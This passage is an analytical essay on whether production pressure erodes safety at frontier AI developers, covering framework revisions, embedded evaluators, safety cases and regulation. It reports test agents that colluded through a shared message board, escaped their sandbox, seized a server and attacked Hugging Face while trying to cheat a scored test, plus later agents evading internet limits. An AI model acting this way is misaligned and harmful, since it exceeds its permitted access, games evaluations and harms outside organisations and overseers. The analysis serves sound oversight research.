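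In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its latest models from months to days. CSO Online's *OpenAI slammed for putting speed over safety* suggested a push for faster releases as a possible reason. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* attributed the cut to a wish to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

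Automation can replace some testing time, but only if it is much faster. The Financial Times quoted a tester of an earlier model, GPT-4, who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a particular danger and are equally likely to find it on any day. Six months of testing would find it about 95% of the time, and one week about 11%. To do as well in a week, automated tests would have to work about 26 times as fast. They may well be that fast for dangers that someone has already described and written a test for, but this is less likely for dangers nobody has thought of.

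### What the safety frameworks allow

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve companies with published safety frameworks. METR is a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so in ways that take rivals into account:

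| Policy | When the company must stop | How a rival's conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "medium", and no further development if it is above "high" | No provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
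| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor |

OpenAI justified the 2025 provision by saying that a rival's unsafe release could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. Under the provision, OpenAI can relax its requirements only if it confirms that the release has happened, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

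The conditions limit how far one company can go, but they work less well if several companies apply the same reasoning. Suppose a careless developer's release adds a 4% annual chance of a catastrophe, and ten other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Each could plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they would add another three points. Rasmussen described the same problem in the decisions that led to the Zeebrugge disaster.

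Anthropic's February 2026 revision was a larger change, because it dropped the core pledge to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving safety. Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". His argument was reasonable, because if a careful company stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops.

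Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his account shows how a strict rule can distort the measurement it depends on, much as bonuses for low injury rates can. Dropping the pledge removes that pressure, but Anthropic could also have removed it by keeping the pledge and giving the measurement to someone who gains nothing from a release.

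Gallagher also argues that Anthropic weakened its legal obligations. California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, leaving the detailed commitments in a policy with no legal force. Both documents are public, but Gallagher's view that Anthropic was minimising its obligations is an inference. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies.

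Her article lists several disputes over whether other companies followed their frameworks:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating also required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability.
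- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- Google released an updated version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think system that more than doubled the score of an earlier Gemini 3 model on a reasoning test. It relied at first on safety evaluations of the older model, then said it had also carried out additional ones.

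The releases and scores are documented, but nobody has shown that commercial pressure decided any of the three cases. The companies gave technical reasons for each. Still, all three chose to release the model despite the doubt, and no outside body had the authority to overrule them.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. But they found a way to exchange messages through a shared server, and they broke out of the test environment onto the internet.

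METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them, and OpenAI set them out in its own technical report in August:

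| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
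| 5 July | The shared server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the routes it had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17–20 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents | On 20 July OpenAI linked the two and stopped the test |

OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The table resembles the record at Texas City, where many people had seen part of the danger. But OpenAI's responders had weeks rather than years to understand the danger, and nothing quite like it had happened before.

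The report identifies several organisational weaknesses. The agents' behaviour did not fit OpenAI's existing categories of safety or security incident, so it was unclear which teams had to be involved. The company therefore plans to specify who must respond and who has the authority to pause work. It had also monitored models' written reasoning mainly in employees' everyday use of coding agents, and less in research. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them.

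Faulty test questions contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded some agents for getting round obstacles in ways their developers never intended. OpenAI wrote that the scale of its training made it hard to check that every problem could be solved as intended. A company in less of a hurry might have checked more of them, though that is an inference.

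OpenAI's lessons and planned changes do not mention schedule pressure. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the company limited the report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its procedures separately. The outside investigators did not examine the question either. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, but their terms of reference did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned remedies.

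OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. Unlike the Columbia board and the NTSB, they depended on an invitation. They took no payment, but acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by their awareness that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

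The direct evidence of schedule pressure comes from the press. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, according to its report, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that OpenAI added no security measures. A company spokesman said that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously, but recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

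If the report is accurate, it is strong evidence that the release schedule led executives to reject a safety measure, but it does not establish that the schedule caused the attack. The model responsible for most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date applied to it directly. The schedule could still have affected the monitoring of the whole test programme. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

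One of OpenAI's reforms addresses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Like the right to stop work in other industries, the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It will help only if staff do not suffer for false alarms.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

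In the weeks after the attack, other developers looked for similar incidents. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta also found that one of its models had reached outside systems. Both companies traced these cases to the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had left the models with internet access during tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for testing AI models safely.

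In the newspaper's account, the companies gave a technical cause, a misconfiguration, and did not mention schedule pressure. The more useful organisational finding is that two competitors relied on one contractor, so a single error weakened the protection at both. Someone who inspected only Anthropic's written safety policy would have missed this shared dependence. Anthropic took months to discover the earliest case, which suggests that nobody was routinely checking whether the tests were isolated.

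OpenAI had also needed outside help to detect what its models were doing. One of its security engineers told a conference in August that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack. All three companies had built tests to measure dangerous behaviour but had not adequately monitored the tests. The next section considers whether this record amounts to the normalisation of deviance, as Barkett and colleagues argue.

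### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI and Anthropic later stopped valuable work, which is the best evidence that production did not simply override safety. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Axios reported that the company had also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model.

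A further pause followed in September. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round its internet restrictions on the 20th. The company then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Late that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

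Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers.

These steps probably cost a lot. If a new model would bring in an extra $125 million a week, as in the earlier example, a month's delay would cost about half a billion dollars. A company that always put output first would not have accepted that. The evidence for the pauses in training comes mostly from the companies' own announcements, and outsiders have not verified how complete the pauses were. The evidence for the cancelled release comes from press reports.

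Nearly all the pauses also came after public embarrassment. By late August OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and other states had told it to preserve documents. Boeing, too, cut its production rate only after the second crash. In Cooke's model, incidents make managers more careful, but their commitment weakens again once the incidents stop. OpenAI's conduct in early July fits that pattern. Hacking tests resumed within two days after agents took over an internal server without any outsider knowing, whereas the pauses lasted weeks after the agents later attacked another company and the public knew. The later incident was also much more serious, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

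OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as a response to publicity, because the reported reason was a result from the company's own tests, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. A safety framework should lead to decisions like this. But OpenAI was already under investigation at the time, and its previous incidents were still in the news. A similar decision after a quiet year, with a rival about to release a stronger model, would be better evidence that the company's safeguards can withstand commercial pressure.

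## Whether the industrial lessons apply to AI developers

The argument from mines, refineries and aircraft factories to AI developers has four steps:

1. Competition puts AI developers under production pressure.
2. Production pressure erodes safety systems that lack independent checks.
3. AI developers largely check themselves.
4. Their safety systems will therefore erode.

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that the industrial lessons apply to AI developers. They do not assume that anyone at these companies is negligent or malicious, and they argue that a developer could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure. As worded, their conclusion follows only if production pressure always erodes unchecked safety systems. The industrial evidence shows a tendency, so the argument can establish at most that erosion at AI developers is likely.

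### Competition and unsafe choices

AI developers plainly compete, but the evidence that competition makes them less careful is weaker. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

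That figure summarises the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey also described competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts rated how harmful such a race would be and did not test whether competition has that effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a simulated AI race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever had gone further won 100 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in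 which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules made a small risk very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play safe tie and receive 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins the race but has a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected score of about 99 points.

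Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. For example, a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

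The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in a model that included each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not in one that omitted it (p = 0.113). The two estimates apply only when both players had just played safe. When a player had just taken a risk and the opponent had not, the same models imply that being ahead made the player slightly more likely to take another.

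These results are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. Even then, this design could not show that competition causes unsafe development, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who played alone. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas a dangerous AI release could harm everyone, which would presumably make the gamble more tempting. Still, the players' tendency to match a rival's risk resembles the provisions about rivals that OpenAI and Anthropic have written into their policies.

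Production pressure can also arise without a market. Kroll and colleagues cite the US Navy submarine *Scorpion*. The Navy had no customers or share price to protect, but it cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. *Scorpion* was lost in 1968, and the cause is still disputed. A government AI programme racing a foreign rival could face the same pressure.

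### From pressure to erosion

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on disasters and look for each at AI developers:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that people urging caution must show that a release is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance. A model that does well on standard tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
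- Structural secrecy keeps what safety staff know from the people who decide on releases.
- Independent oversight weakens as the overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee.

They illustrate the mechanisms with Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings. Operators there had long worked around minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. Knowledge that could have helped existed in the plant but did not reach the people who needed it.

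All three cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues to show that the mechanisms are general, but that review covered only papers that already used the concept.

The evidence from AI companies is weaker still on some points. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, but three were published in 2018 or earlier, before today's commercial race began. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives put the release timetable ahead of better monitoring, which would support the claim more directly if the report is accurate.

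The statistical studies of industry give better grounds for expecting pressure to harm safety, though they mostly measure everyday injuries. They provide less evidence about independent checks. At US metal mines, injuries and violations rose with metal prices even though government inspectors visited regularly, so outside checks do not cancel the effect of pressure. Randomised inspections at other workplaces did reduce injuries. No study covered so far compares the harm pressure does to safety with and without an independent check, which is the subject of the argument's second step.

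Safeguards also have to exist before they can erode. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI safety standards are still being written while the products are already on sale, so a practice that would count as a departure from standards in an older industry can become the norm. In that respect, some AI developers may be more like Westray, where much of the safety system never worked, than like a refinery that lost safeguards it once had.

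### What is different about AI

Safe limits are much harder to measure for an AI model than for a machine. NASA's engineers could measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, and Alaska Airlines had a numerical limit for wear. There is no agreed scale for a model's tendency to deceive its developers or escape their control. Some models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons testing a finished model is not enough. Barkett and colleagues think the difficulty of measurement makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot detect. The same difficulty makes their thesis harder to test, because a shrinking safety margin would be hard to tell from a stable one.

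AI developers have little accident data to learn from. Suppose they have released 20 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each carried the same risk. That record would still be compatible with a risk as high as 14% per release. In practice, models differ, so even a long record without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

An airline can gradually lengthen a maintenance interval over a decade, whereas an AI developer may replace its models and tests within months. Such rapid replacement leaves less time for slow drift in any one procedure, but it also removes the fixed standard that an auditor could use to recognise it.

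AI developers are also unusually aware of the danger. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that large companies employ substantial safety teams, and that some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies building it. NASA and Boeing had nothing comparable. But awareness was not enough at BP, where managers kept relying on injury figures after engineers had written that these were a poor guide to explosions. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. In their view, permission to raise concerns helps only if the organisation has already decided to act on them, even at a short-term loss.

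People have borrowed industrial methods despite these differences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about how closely to copy them. Some experts would transfer existing controls to AI with minor changes, while others would choose a different tool for each kind of harm. One group tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning. The methods identified hazards but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. This result seems more useful than either of the other two positions because it comes from trying the methods.

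### Is AI itself the hazard?

Kroll and colleagues apply safety science to AI, but they reject the idea of AI "as a disaster in itself" and criticize the attention paid to hypothetical future systems. They argue that harm comes from the whole system in which people use a model, including the data, staff, incentives and management. They give the example of a US healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not seen that using spending as the measure would produce it.

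This approach is useful because it focuses on decisions that managers can change. It also gives a clear reason to object to developers' common practice of treating good test scores and filters on a model's output as evidence of safety, because parts that each work as intended can still combine into a dangerous system.

The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports that objection. Impossible test questions, a shared server and weak monitoring combined to produce it, much as Kroll and colleagues would expect. But the agents' own behaviour was essential to the attack, and they were already in use inside OpenAI, so the danger was real. It also arose during testing, whereas Kroll and colleagues count only deployed systems as AI systems. An investigator who accepted their whole framing could miss risks that arise before release. The industrial argument is compatible with both views, since a pesticide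 plant can have both a dangerous chemical and bad management.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing employees who approved designs on the regulator's behalf. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because Boeing needed a federal certificate to sell its aircraft and no comparable US certificate exists for a frontier model.

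AI developers receive some outside scrutiny. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of models before release since it launched GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models. That assessment did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face four months later. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem either, because it arose much earlier in development.

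In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. The resulting arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property |
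| Staff | Anthropic said embedded evaluators could speak with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved. If others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Publication | No prior approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

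This account of the terms at Anthropic comes mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters had reported earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report, needs permission to publish.

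Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need. Yet the first evaluator it named, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness when they were funded by the programmes they oversaw.

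OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to technical help than to an audit.

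Critics replied that this fell well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company often approves the individual members of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

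One term especially relevant to production pressure bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo might still be able to publish an employee's report of a technical fault, because it could reproduce the fault. A remark that managers had cut a test short to meet a launch date would be much harder to prove. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

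In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, considers the work valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but fairly concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. At both companies, the published rights cover access and publication, but not the power to delay a training run or a release. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have that power over launches.

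### Safety cases, laws and the White House accord

OpenAI presents the outside assessments as a complement to the safety cases it has proposed for training its models. Apollo will examine four claims that such a case might contain: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

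The claim that no model has attempted subversion is only as reliable as the monitoring. If monitors catch half of all attempts and a model has made two, there is a one-in-four chance that they missed both. A safety case would therefore need to establish how well the monitors work before citing the absence of detected attempts as evidence.

A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. Kroll and colleagues suggest making specific people responsible for challenging the safety case's claims. They add that in experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when others could tell that the dissent was only an exercise. Outside assessors are more likely to disagree sincerely, but they need enough access and influence for their disagreement to matter.

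Incident reporting is less developed. Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous system for staff, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the company must first recognise an incident and decide that it qualifies. OpenAI's staff had trouble with this step in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

Under the same law, the state can enforce a developer's published safety framework, but the company decides how much to promise in it. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities for such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet these duties, which apply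 whether or not they sign the code.

Leaders of the main US developers signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves open who will pay the evaluators, what they may see and whom they will report to. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord but does not keep Altman's promise, which suggests that the accord demands little.

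| Industrial safeguard | AI counterpart | Required by law? | Independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | METR at Anthropic | No | Mostly, in what it publishes. Anthropic chose METR and controls its access |
| Outside inspection | Four assessors at OpenAI | No | Partly. OpenAI chose them and limits whom they can speak to or quote |
| Safety case | OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training | No | No, though outsiders will test some of the claims |
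| Incident reporting | Reports to the state of California | Yes | Partly. The state receives the reports, but the developer makes them |
| Enforceable safety duties | California's law on safety frameworks | Yes | Partly. The state enforces what the developer has written |
| Enforceable safety duties | EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Yes, in enforcement |
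| Outside audit | White House accord | No | Partly. Companies choose their auditors |

Voluntary standards can still acquire some legal force. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a US court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not have one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly find an AI developer negligent for omitting a cheap, well-known precaution, even if its rivals omitted it too. Like Canada's Westray law, negligence liability would apply only after someone had suffered harm.

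In late 2026, AI developers still largely checked themselves, though less so than a year earlier. The most independent check, METR's work at Anthropic, depends on a promise that Anthropic could withdraw. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation, and none of the voluntary arrangements provides such access.

### Do policy changes follow safety findings or rivals?

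Even if the first three steps are sound, they only give reasons to expect erosion and don't show that it has happened. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun", since resignations and rewritten policies could also come from organisations that are learning. They propose using a company's policy changes to distinguish learning from normalising risk. Changes at a company that is learning should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen its limits, while changes at one that is normalising risk should follow competitors' moves, become more permissive and make more allowance for rivals.

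The major revisions so far mostly fit the second pattern. OpenAI's 2025 revision added its provision about rivals, and in 2026 Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. But one of the designers of Anthropic's policy also said the company had learned from experience that the pledge put pressure on its risk assessments. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after a serious alert fits the learning pattern better, because it followed a safety failure and made the company's practice stricter.

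Two framework revisions at two companies that watch each other closely are far too few to settle the matter. Timing is also weak evidence because rivals release models so often. If important launches came at random, once every three weeks on average, a policy revision on any date would have about a 76% chance of coming within 30 days after a launch. Researchers would need to compare the number of revisions that closely follow launches with the number expected by chance. They could also ask readers who don't know the date or company to judge whether each revision made the policy stricter or looser.

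A safety finding can also lead to a weaker rule. Kroll and colleagues describe a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department that showed rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A count that treated every change made after a finding as learning would have included this one.

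The test also cannot distinguish normalisation from a deliberate, open decision. NASA's engineers believed they were still meeting an acceptable standard, whereas Anthropic announced that it was giving up a commitment and explained why. If policies loosened whenever rivals moved, that would be good evidence that competition weakens written commitments, but it would not show that anyone had stopped noticing the risk.

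A policy's wording is weak evidence of how much protection it provides in practice. A company could leave a strict framework unchanged for years while giving its testers less and less time. The embedded evaluators could record figures that the public documents omit: how many days of testing each model received, how many serious findings the developer fixed before release, and how long staff took to pause after an alert. If those figures worsened as launch dates approached or after a rival's release, and better tests did not explain why, they would be much stronger evidence of erosion than any change in the policies.
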